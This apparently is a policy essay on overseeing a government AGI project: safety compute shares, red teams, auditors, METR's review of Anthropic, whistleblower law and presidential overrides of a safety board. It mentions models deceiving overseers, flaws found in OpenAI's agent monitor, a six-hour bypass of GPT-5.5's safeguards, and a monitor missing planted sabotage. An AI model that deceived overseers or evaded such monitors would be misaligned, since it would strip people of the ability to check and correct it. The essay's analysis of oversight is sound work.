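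The best time to spend the reserved share depends on how good AI systems become at alignment research. Gan's model favours spending early unless safety research becomes productive quickly enough as AI improves. The AI Futures Project expects time late in the process to be more valuable, partly because smarter AI could help with alignment. A cautious law could set a high minimum from the start and let the board raise it when AI systems proved useful as researchers. Letting managers save most of the share for later would repeat the weakness in OpenAI's pledge.

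Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a cap on how much AI may speed up the project's research but does not give a number. The project could base the cap on how many qualified reviewers it has. Suppose 20 reviewers could keep up with the research if people did it without AI. With 60 reviewers, the project could allow a threefold acceleration. A tenfold acceleration would require 200, unless they checked the work much less thoroughly.

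Such a cap would be difficult to measure because officials would have to estimate how fast people would have worked without AI, an estimate that becomes more speculative every month that AI does most of the work. The AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would be easier to check because an inspector could look up the date. But thousands of copies of an older model could still produce more work than people could review, so the age rule would not replace the cap.

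Neither proposal settles how to treat AI labour used for safety. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research from the age rule, unless the exemption became too complicated or too easy to abuse. An exemption from the speed cap would give alignment research a chance to catch up, but it would also let untrusted systems produce safety results faster than anyone could check them, and those results might end up in a safety case. A sensible exemption would cover running experiments but not accepting their conclusions.

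The reserved share could also change automatically. IFP, a think tank, proposes identifying the kinds of automated AI research that pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Once a developer crossed a threshold, policy would encourage it to move resources from that research into safety or into wider use of existing AI. For a state project, a binding version might raise the reserved share from 20 to 50 percent when a model reached the board's reporting threshold. Safety teams would then get more resources when the danger increased, without having to argue for a bigger budget first.

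### Money without authority

A safety team with plenty of chips can still be overruled on every important decision. It might show that a model was deceiving its overseers, and the programme director could continue anyway. The genome programme had secure funding but little influence over policy. A generous budget could even make matters worse if officials cited it as proof that the project was safe.

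OpenAI's experience also suggests that a safety team may never receive its reserved share if it has no authority over it. Several of Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only member of the Superalignment team with enough standing to win compute for it, and that its problems getting compute worsened after he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. In both accounts, the managers who promised the compute also decided whether to provide it.

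Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike's resignation by emphasising rigorous testing of models in development and "harmony of safety and capabilities". There is a reasonable case for closely linking safety and capabilities work, because researchers in a separate team may study problems that the engineers do not have, or find a solution that nobody builds into the next model. A state project could require some of the reserved share to pay for safety researchers who work alongside the main training teams. If the training managers controlled those researchers' time, however, the reserved share would soon stop supporting safety work in practice.

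The best reply to the objection is that authority also achieves little without research. A board that refuses a weak safety case cannot produce a better one itself, and its refusal becomes harder to defend with each month of waiting. Reserved compute gives the project a way to earn approval. It also lets researchers repeat the technical team's experiments and check whether reassuring results hold up.

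The two powers could reinforce each other if the board, rather than the programme director, controlled the reserved share. The project could set the software that assigns chips to hold new capabilities jobs whenever safety research had received less than its share. A director who wanted the next training run to start on time would then have a reason to make sure the safety teams got their chips.

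## Who would check the project's claims from the inside?

Even a board that controlled the chips would learn most of what it knew about a model from the people who had built it and wanted to use it. The audit and risk-monitoring teams in Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would give the board other sources of information, and so would a formal channel for staff who disagree with a decision. The board would also need a red team, a group that looks for failures in a model or in the safety argument for it.

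### Four different jobs

A red team tries to make the model misbehave, get past its safeguards, or find a step in the safety case that does not follow. An auditor checks whether the project followed its rules, for instance whether a test took place before the vote that relied on it. A risk monitoring team estimates the chance of catastrophe if the project passes the next gate. A dissent channel lets staff raise problems that none of these people thought to look for.

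An auditor can truthfully confirm that a team ran every required test even if the tests were useless. A red team can prove that a safeguard has a flaw by getting past it, but a failed attempt shows only that those attackers could not get past it in the time they had.

Red teams also need to test systems again after repairs. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing the system that monitors its internal AI agents, and found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that experts at Britain's AI Security Institute found a general way past the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours but could not properly test the final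 fix. A state project could keep a gate shut until the red team had attacked the repaired version.

Hastings-Woodhouse would have the auditors do the red team's work. Her model is Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which runs experiments to show how the company's own alignment methods could fail. Combining the jobs would require fewer staff, which matters because few people know both AI and auditing. But people who find a flaw are usually asked how to fix it, so the auditors would later have to audit their own advice. A project with enough staff would do better to keep the jobs separate.

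Some auditors would already have jurisdiction. Federal agencies have inspectors general, who can read agency records, subpoena information and take complaints from whistleblowers. If the project were a Pentagon contract, the Defense Department's inspector general could investigate it, and the Government Accountability Office could examine its spending, as it did for Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either office has the technical knowledge to test an AI project's risk management. She suggests a special inspector general with a specialist staff, like those Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan and the 2008 bank bailout.

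### Separating estimates from decisions

The case for a separate risk monitoring team comes from a 1983 National Research Council report that dealt mainly with hazardous chemicals. Someone who both estimates a risk and decides how much danger to accept for a benefit may let the decision bias the estimate. For example, a director who had already concluded that China's progress justified another training run would find it easier to believe that the run was safe.

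The Council wanted a clear distinction between the two tasks but did not recommend separate staff, because it feared that the two groups would stop talking to each other. Hastings-Woodhouse would separate the staff because the stakes are higher and fear of a rival could distort the estimates. She would have the safety, audit and risk teams meet weekly to share information.

Weekly meetings only partly address the Council's concern. Much of the important information about a training run is in unfinished experiments or known only to the people running them, and those people choose what to mention at a meeting. The estimators would need direct access to raw test results and training records. The project could also lend them researchers from the training teams for a few months at a time, although a researcher who expected to return to the same manager might be careful about what to say.

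At each gate, the team would estimate the probability of each bad outcome and the total risk of continuing. The total matters because small risks accumulate. If a project accepted a 2 percent chance of catastrophe at each of 20 gates, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 percent, though no single report would look alarming.

Nobody can yet measure a 2 percent risk of this kind. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that there are no established methods and that experts disagree enormously, but she expects forecasts about the next stage of development to be better than long-range ones. The team could build a track record by predicting things it can check within months, such as the next model's test scores. She would also let the team use the project's own models as forecasters, with the board's approval. That seems unwise if a model is forecasting the danger it poses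 itself.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of loss of control is too young to support much of the current talk about "verifying" and "auditing". Companies do not make standard claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded that the evidence itself should be open to scrutiny. If checkers have to rely on judgement, it matters more that they are independent and that others can examine their reasoning.

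### METR inside Anthropic

The checkers' independence depends on who hires, pays and dismisses them, what they may see, who reads their report, and whether the report can reach the legislature without the project's permission. METR's study of Anthropic did well on some of these tests and badly on others.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. That is roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, including the date each became available to most staff, which outsiders cannot learn from product launches. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not ask to try those models itself and that Anthropic could refuse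 individual requests.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. An estimate of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that this score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny explains that this may be because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks.

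METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. A risk team that relied on staff impressions could badly misjudge the pace of the whole project, because an engineer who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run.

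The study also showed that a public report can sound more certain than its private version. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, a private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two, which it described as more likely too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

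METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Cotra thought after reading the November assessment that the company had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". An auditor looking only for false statements might have passed the August wording, because it accurately described a figure just below two as below two, but only someone who had read both versions could see how much the public one left out.

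Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Any state project should give its checkers at least the same right to explain redactions, so that readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

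Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it split its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. An auditor would need to know that split to enforce a reserved share of compute for safety.

In September, before the assessment appeared, SE Gyges (2026) answered the question in the title of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat no. METR had about 35 employees, some of whom had close social ties to people at AI companies. It refused cash from the companies but accepted tokens, the units in which they sell access to their models. Anthropic could also end the arrangement at any time. The assessment disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

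METR's record is better than one would expect from Gyges's argument. It publicly faulted the August report, and in May METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But METR acknowledges that it could lose future access by criticising redactions, so Gyges's point about who controls that access still holds.

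The report has not reached a legislature in full either. On 27 November, the House of Commons committee that covers business and technology asked for the unredacted version. It had to ask Anthropic, the company being checked, because METR was not free to hand over the evidence. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December on the grounds that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

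### The Pentagon's independent tester

Congress tried to solve this problem for weapons in 1983, when it created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director oversees tests of new weapons under realistic conditions, with ordinary troops instead of the manufacturer's engineers. The table compares the legal positions of the director, METR at Anthropic, and the special inspectors general.

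| | METR at Anthropic | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Special inspectors general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and dismisses the checker? | Anthropic grants access and can end it | The president, with the Senate's consent to the appointment; the president must give Congress reasons for a dismissal | The president, in some cases with the Senate's consent to the appointment |
| Who pays? | Donors; Anthropic supplies tokens | Congress, through the defence budget | Congress |
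| What may the checker see? | What Anthropic agrees to show | The Pentagon records the director considers necessary | Agency records, with a power of subpoena |
| Who reads the report? | The public, after Anthropic's redactions | The defence secretary, other senior officials and Congress; the public sees part of it | Agency heads, Congress and usually the public |
| Can it reach the legislature? | Only in redacted form so far | Yes, at the same time as it reaches the secretary | Yes, every quarter |

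The Pentagon also cannot take a major weapon beyond low-rate production until the director has told Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. Production can go ahead even if the report is bad.

The F-35 fighter shows the limits of this rule. It finished its operational tests only in 2023 and received approval for full production in March 2024. By then, the manufacturer had built about 1,000 aircraft in what was officially low-rate production. An AGI project could similarly call its use of a model "limited" while thousands of copies worked on the model's successor. The law would have to state how many copies the project could run before the tester reported, and what it could use them for.

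The office's legal powers did not protect it from staff cuts. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reduction from 94 people to 46, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. Some duplication was likely, because the armed services have their own test organisations. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, objected that such a small office could not provide adequate oversight.

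The director's duties are set by statute, so the cut didn't change them. The office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes. If that number stayed the same, the cut would have raised the load from at least two programmes per person to at least four. The savings appear in the next budget, but thin testing does most of its harm years later, when a weapon fails in use. To create a similar tester for an AGI project, Congress would need to write a minimum staff and budget into the law, along with the right to report.

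### What secrecy would change

Checkers with security clearances inside a state project might see more than METR did, including the unreleased models, but very few people could read their reports. METR could at least publish its main conclusion and say that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence. In a classified project, officials could classify both the conclusion and the fact that they had removed anything.

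Anthropic's reason for its redactions would also apply more strongly to a government project. An estimate of algorithmic progress might help a competing company, and a government would be even less willing to let a military rival see it. The Pentagon's test office already puts some findings in a restricted edition of its annual report.

The defence secretary could block an inspector general's audit before it starts. The law allows this if the audit needs access to intelligence or sensitive operational plans and the secretary considers blocking it necessary for national security. That exception could cover almost everything in an AGI project built to outpace China. The secretary must explain the decision to Congress.

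Secrecy is a good reason to withhold the evidence from the public, but not from cleared legislators. Congress could require the checkers to send their full report to named committees at the same time as to the project's leaders, and let the checkers decide what to leave out of any public version. The committees would need their own technical staff to assess the hundreds of pages they received.

The executive branch grants security clearances and can revoke them, so it could remove a checker without formally dismissing them. A project could reduce this risk by letting the board, not the programme director, approve any suspension of a checker's access.

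### Dissent and whistleblowing

Harris and Harris were told that executives at some leading AI companies had shut down their own researchers' calls for better security. They also quote a former researcher who described companies trying to crack down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. In a state project, the government would be the employer, so staff would need somewhere else to take a complaint.

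Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only inform leaders of a disagreement from those that require somebody to resolve it. For technical disputes, she prefers the second kind, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for "differing professional opinions". An employee who thinks the agency has made a safety mistake submits a written objection. A three-person panel reviews it, ideally made up of people with relevant expertise from outside the employee's chain of command. The employee can appeal the decision.

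Members of an AGI project's internal audit team could sit on the panel. Hastings-Woodhouse would also let a surrogate argue the case so that the person who raised it could stay anonymous, because fear of retaliation has often deterred people from using such channels. Anonymity would be hard to preserve if only four people had seen the relevant test result.

The nuclear process can also be slow. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the commission's senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the reactors could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The commission rejected his objection and then, in September 2014, his appeal, and the reactors kept running throughout. An AGI project with a gate every few months could have replaced the disputed model several times in that period. Its panel would need a deadline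 of days or weeks, and the project would have to hold off on the disputed step until the panel ruled.

Staff who went outside the channel would have uneven legal protection. The Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal whistleblower complaints, says it is "untested" whether existing law protects employees who use a dissent channel. The defence act for 2013 set up a pilot scheme to protect contractors, and Congress made the scheme permanent in 2016. It covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". A researcher who saw a few signs of deception in a model might not be able to show that the danger was either substantial or specific. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

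The gaps would be wider if an intelligence agency ran the project. The main whistleblower laws for federal employees and contractors exclude those agencies. Their staff can take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general and then to the congressional intelligence committees, but differences of opinion about public policy don't count as urgent concerns. Officials could describe an argument over whether to train a larger model as such a difference.

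Losing a clearance can end a career in classified work. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Later rules forbid agencies from revoking clearances in retaliation for whistleblowing, but appeals stay within the executive branch. A law founding an AGI project could let any cleared worker report a safety concern directly to the project's safety board and the congressional intelligence committees. If the worker lost a clearance within a year, the agency would have to prove to someone outside the project that the report was not the reason.

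## Can a president or an emergency override the safety board?

Hastings-Woodhouse leaves open what happens if a president wants to go ahead after the board has refused. Under American law as of December 2026, the president could almost certainly fire every member. Firing them would not necessarily get a model approved, because Congress can still decide how many votes approval requires and what the project may spend without approval.

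### Dismissing the members

From 1935 until 2026, Congress could protect members of many federal boards by letting the president remove them only "for cause", which usually meant inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The protection rested on *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a Supreme Court decision about a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those faults. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

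On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. Because the Constitution gives that power to the president, he reasoned, the president must be able to remove anyone who wields it. The Court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

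The decision formally covers only the FTC, but dozens of other boards have similar protections, which now look legally precarious, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). One is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose statute lists the same three grounds for removal as the FTC's. In June 2025 Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. A commissioner dismissed this way would now be unlikely to get the job back.

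An AGI safety board that controlled only the government's own researchers might argue that it was different. The justices did not define the limits of executive power, and their clearest example was an agency that carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties", which such a board would not do. The argument is weak because deciding what government employees may do is close to the core of running the executive branch, and under soft nationalization the board would also give orders to companies. A purely advisory body like the DNFSB would have a better claim to protection from dismissal for its members. Congress would therefore have to choose between giving the board power to stop the project and protecting its members from dismissal by the president.

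The Federal Reserve has so far been exempt from the new rule. On the same day, the justices voted 5–4 to keep one of its governors, Lisa Cook, in office while she challenges her dismissal, Ballotpedia reported. They treated the central bank as a special case with its own historical tradition going back to the first national banks, a history that a board founded to supervise AGI would not have.

Congress may have more room to protect the people below the board. The Court did not settle whether the president can directly remove "inferior officers", who answer to a department head or another senior official, and older cases let Congress restrict the removal of some of them. The project's auditors, or the person on duty to carry out a halt, might therefore be harder to remove than the board's members. However, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Gillian Metzger, a law professor at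 Columbia University, thinks the opinion was broad enough to give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees.

A duty to give notice before a dismissal is a weaker protection and can achieve little. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in one night. A 2022 law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal, and he gave neither. That September Judge Ana Reyes ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued, because he could give proper notice and dismiss them again a month later. A month could be valuable in an AGI project if the official stayed at work and could warn Congress. The charter would have to state that no dismissal takes effect until the notice period ends, but after *Slaughter* a court might reject even that delay.

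### Empty seats and other agencies

A president who dismissed two opponents on the board could leave their seats empty, making approval easier if the charter counted only sitting members. But the Congressional Research Service notes that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority, and that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies.

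Suppose the board had five seats, approval took four votes regardless of vacancies, and no more than three members could belong to one party. A president who dismissed the two members who had voted no would be left with three supporters, too few to approve anything. To get a fourth vote, the president would have to nominate someone from outside the president's party and win the Senate's consent. The president might find an agreeable independent, and the Senate might be friendly, but the process would take time and alert people outside the executive branch. Congress would also need to forbid temporary members, whom the president could install without the Senate.

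For most agencies, the drawback of such rules is that they may delay or prevent action. If an AGI board deadlocked, the model would at least stay off, but a hostile Senate could also stop the project by refusing to confirm any board members, perhaps for reasons unrelated to safety.

The president could also leave the board alone and move the work elsewhere. If the law gave the board authority only over an AGI project at the Energy Department, the Pentagon could train the next model under another name. A company could also train it with private money and then sell the government access. To prevent this, Congress would have to define the board's jurisdiction by activity. The law would require the board's approval for any training run above a set level of effective compute, and for any government use of a model above a set level of capability, whichever agency or contractor was responsible.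 The intelligence agencies would probably ask for an exemption. If they got one, a president could avoid the board by moving the work to them.

### Emergencies and waivers

The Defense Production Act allows the executive branch to make companies accept national defence contracts and to control the distribution of essential materials and services. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a president could use it to take so much computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model, though whether this is feasible without the approval of Congress or the courts is disputed. The Act could supply a project with chips and staff, but it contains no general power to set aside safety rules in other statutes. It protects companies from damages and penalties for obeying orders issued under it, so a contractor ordered to restart a halted run would have less reason to refuse.

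Declaring a national emergency does not suspend ordinary law. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declaration activates powers that Congress has already written into other statutes, and the president has to name the ones he intends to use. If the AGI charter contained no emergency exception, a declaration would activate nothing in it.

The president might then claim a power that comes directly from the Constitution. Harry Truman tried this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In the most influential opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. An AGI charter should therefore state that neither an emergency nor a defence production order can replace the board's approval. But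 the case concerned private property at home, and a president's lawyers would argue that running an AGI project is closer to commanding the armed forces.

Waivers are more dangerous to a safety rule than unlawful overrides because a president can use them without breaking the law. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework for AI in national security. It banned some uses, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and set minimum practices, including testing and monitoring, for other high-impact uses. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice in writing after finding that following it would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations.

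The first ground is sensible, since a safety procedure can sometimes make things worse. The second could make the rule ineffective, because every halt impedes operations and the agency that wanted the system would decide how much disruption was acceptable. If an AGI charter copied that wording, the programme director could cite almost any refusal as a reason for a waiver.

The framework accompanied a memorandum that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had called for, and Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Whatever formal force the framework retains, the Pentagon has moved towards fewer conditions. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under such a clause, a supplier could not add its own safety limits to those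 in the law, so a project whose founding law said little about safety would have few limits.

### Secrecy and the right to sue

The executive branch could classify the board's refusal along with the rest of the project. Members who described it in public might then go to prison, and the White House could tell Congress only that the board had "raised questions". Like the project's checkers, board members would need the right to report to Congress without permission.

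A bolder president could ignore the refusal and order the staff to proceed. The board would struggle to sue, because the Justice Department normally represents federal agencies and the president could dismiss members who tried. Individual legislators who sued would probably fail too. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress could not challenge a law merely because it reduced their power.

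A member of the public who sued would have to show a concrete injury that had happened or was about to happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a secret surveillance programme because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their communications. Someone who feared a secret AI model would face the same difficulty, and after an actual loss of control, there might be nobody able to sue.

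Even people with obvious injuries can lose in court if the evidence is secret. In the 1990s, workers sued over the burning of toxic waste at an Air Force base near Groom Lake in Nevada, better known as Area 51. The government claimed that the evidence was a state secret, and the courts dismissed the case. President Bill Clinton also exempted the base from any hazardous-waste rule that would have required it to disclose classified information. The exemption lasted a year, but he and his successors kept renewing it.

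### The Anthropic cases

A company that loses government business has a clearer right to sue. Anthropic used that right in 2026, after refusing to remove two contract limits that barred the Pentagon from using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or the mass surveillance of Americans. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had never before applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

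Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. MLex's *Trump administration actions against Anthropic 'illegal and baseless,' US judge rules* (2026) reported that she accepted that the government is owed deference on weighty questions of national security. But the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling the company a danger. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin's finding that this was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished a critic.

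The designation under the other law remained in force. On 3 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memorandum had supported the exclusion, announced that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). Michael later became one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold that second designation. It rested on a 2018 law covering the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter. Anthropic had told the court that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Claude's restrictions had more than once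 blocked tasks government users requested, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority left it to the president and the secretary to "balance the competing risks".

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she took "manipulate" to mean deliberate, deceptive subversion, which would not include a supplier openly enforcing its contract. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

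The majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions under the other law, which has a narrower definition. The outcome therefore depended on a few words in each statute and on each judge's attitude to the military. The criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) is that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

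If the September ruling stands, company refusals will be a poor substitute for a safety board. If a company under soft nationalization refused to run a model it considered unsafe, officials could argue that the refusal itself made the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing, saying that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

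The case was also slow by the standards of AI development. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the challenge, citing an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court sped up the case but still took until 200 days after Anthropic sued to decide it. A project that reached a gate every 55 days would have passed three gates in that time.

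Anthropic complained that the Pentagon had acted without telling it in advance. The majority held that any error was harmless, because the company later received the evidence and failed to change Hegseth's mind. A court might rule the same way against a safety board that learned of an override a month late, unless the board's charter made overrides invalid without prior notice.

If somebody could bring the case, judges would have a stronger reason to enforce a board's power than Anthropic's contract limits. Congress would have given the board its power, whereas Anthropic was defending limits in a contract that the government no longer wanted.

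### Making an override costly

A determined president will probably find some way around a refusal, so it may be wiser to provide one lawful override and make it burdensome to use. Congress would need to do this at the start. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in *Slaughter* that a president would probably veto any later law that reduced presidential power, so Congress might need two-thirds of both houses to pass it.

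The firmest legal control is over funding. Congress could fund a training run or an internal use only while that activity had the board's approval or a valid override. Under the Antideficiency Act, an official who knowingly spends money that Congress has not provided can go to prison for up to two years. Apparently nobody has ever been convicted under the Act, but budget officers whose help the president needed would risk prosecution. Like the share reserved for safety research, the restriction would have to cover computing time as well as money. Funding for security and for shutting a model down safely should continue even without approval or an override.

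The override should be a written order that the president signs personally. It should name the model, the permitted use and the number of copies, give the president's reasons, and attach the board's objection. Without such an order, an aide could tell the programme director that the White House was happy to proceed, and the president could deny having agreed if something went wrong.

The rules for covert action offer a model for telling Congress about an override. Before the CIA begins a secret operation abroad, the president must sign a "finding" that the operation is important to national security and must normally report it to the congressional intelligence committees. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can limit the report to eight congressional leaders. If there is no time to write a finding first, the president has 48 hours to put the decision in writing. A finding cannot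 authorise an operation that has already taken place.

An AGI charter could borrow most of the covert-action rules, including the 48-hour exception for an attack in progress. But it would need its own override power, because a covert-action finding cannot authorise breaking any federal statute. The eight congressional leaders, like the committees, would also need technical staff to advise them.

An expiry date keeps a temporary exception from becoming permanent only if the president can't renew it alone, as presidents did with the exception at Groom Lake. Congress can't reserve a right to cancel overrides with a simple vote, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that such measures must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto them. When Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the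 House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override the veto.

The charter should make the override end automatically. If an override continued until Congress stopped it, 34 of the 100 senators could keep it in force by voting to sustain the president's veto. If it expired after 30 days unless Congress extended it by law, the president would need majorities in both houses to continue it. The charter would also have to forbid a second override for the same model and use.

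### Two people at the switch

Harris and Harris want safeguards "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no one person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. The comparison is awkward because the American president can order a nuclear strike alone. Further down the chain, the military's two-person rule requires two people to confirm and carry out an order. This prevents a lone officer from launching a weapon, but it does not let the two reject a valid order they think is unwise.

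An AGI project could use the rule for the same limited purpose. Two custodians, one from the project and one from the board's staff, would have to enter their credentials before a halted model could run. They would check only that the board had approved the use or that the president had signed an override. This would stop a programme director from restarting the model by falsely claiming White House approval, without giving the custodians a veto over an elected president.

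Requiring a second signature on the override, perhaps from the attorney general, would go further. The president could dismiss an attorney general who refused to sign, but doing so would have political consequences. In 1973 Richard Nixon lost his attorney general and deputy attorney general in one evening before a third official agreed to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The resignations made the public aware that something was wrong and added to the pressure for impeachment. In a secret project, the charter would have to ensure that at least Congress learned why the official had left.

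### One refusal under two charters

In a hypothetical case, a project asks its board to let 5,000 copies of a new model do AI research for an unlimited period. In tests, the monitoring system missed one in five planted acts of sabotage. Three members vote yes and two vote no, but approval requires four yes votes. The president, who has heard that a rival is four months behind, wants to start immediately.

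| | Weak charter | Strong charter |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to approve | Two-thirds of the members in office | Four, regardless of vacancies |
| Work covered | The Energy Department's project | Any agency or contractor above set thresholds |
| Override | A waiver by the programme director | An order signed by the president, with the board's objection attached |
| Notice to Congress | "Timely" | Before the model runs, or within 48 hours during an attack |
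| Duration | Unlimited | 30 days, once, unless Congress extends it |
| Money and computing time | Available for any AI research | Blocked without approval or a valid override |
| Who can start the model? | The programme director | Two custodians acting together |

Under the weak charter, the president dismisses the two members who voted no. The other three vote again the next morning and approve the model unanimously, and it starts work that afternoon. Six weeks later, when the copies have already written much of the code for the next model, a congressional committee hears in a classified briefing that the board approved the use. The statement is true, nobody has broken the law, and the president didn't need the waiver.

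Under the strong charter, the same dismissals give the president only three of the four required votes. Moving the model to the Pentagon does not help, because the board's authority covers work there too. The president therefore signs an override, sends it to the intelligence committees with the two dissenting members' objection, and lets the custodians start the model on the third day. If Congress does not extend the override, the software withdraws the model's permission 30 days later. Meanwhile, the project can improve its monitoring and ask the board to vote again.

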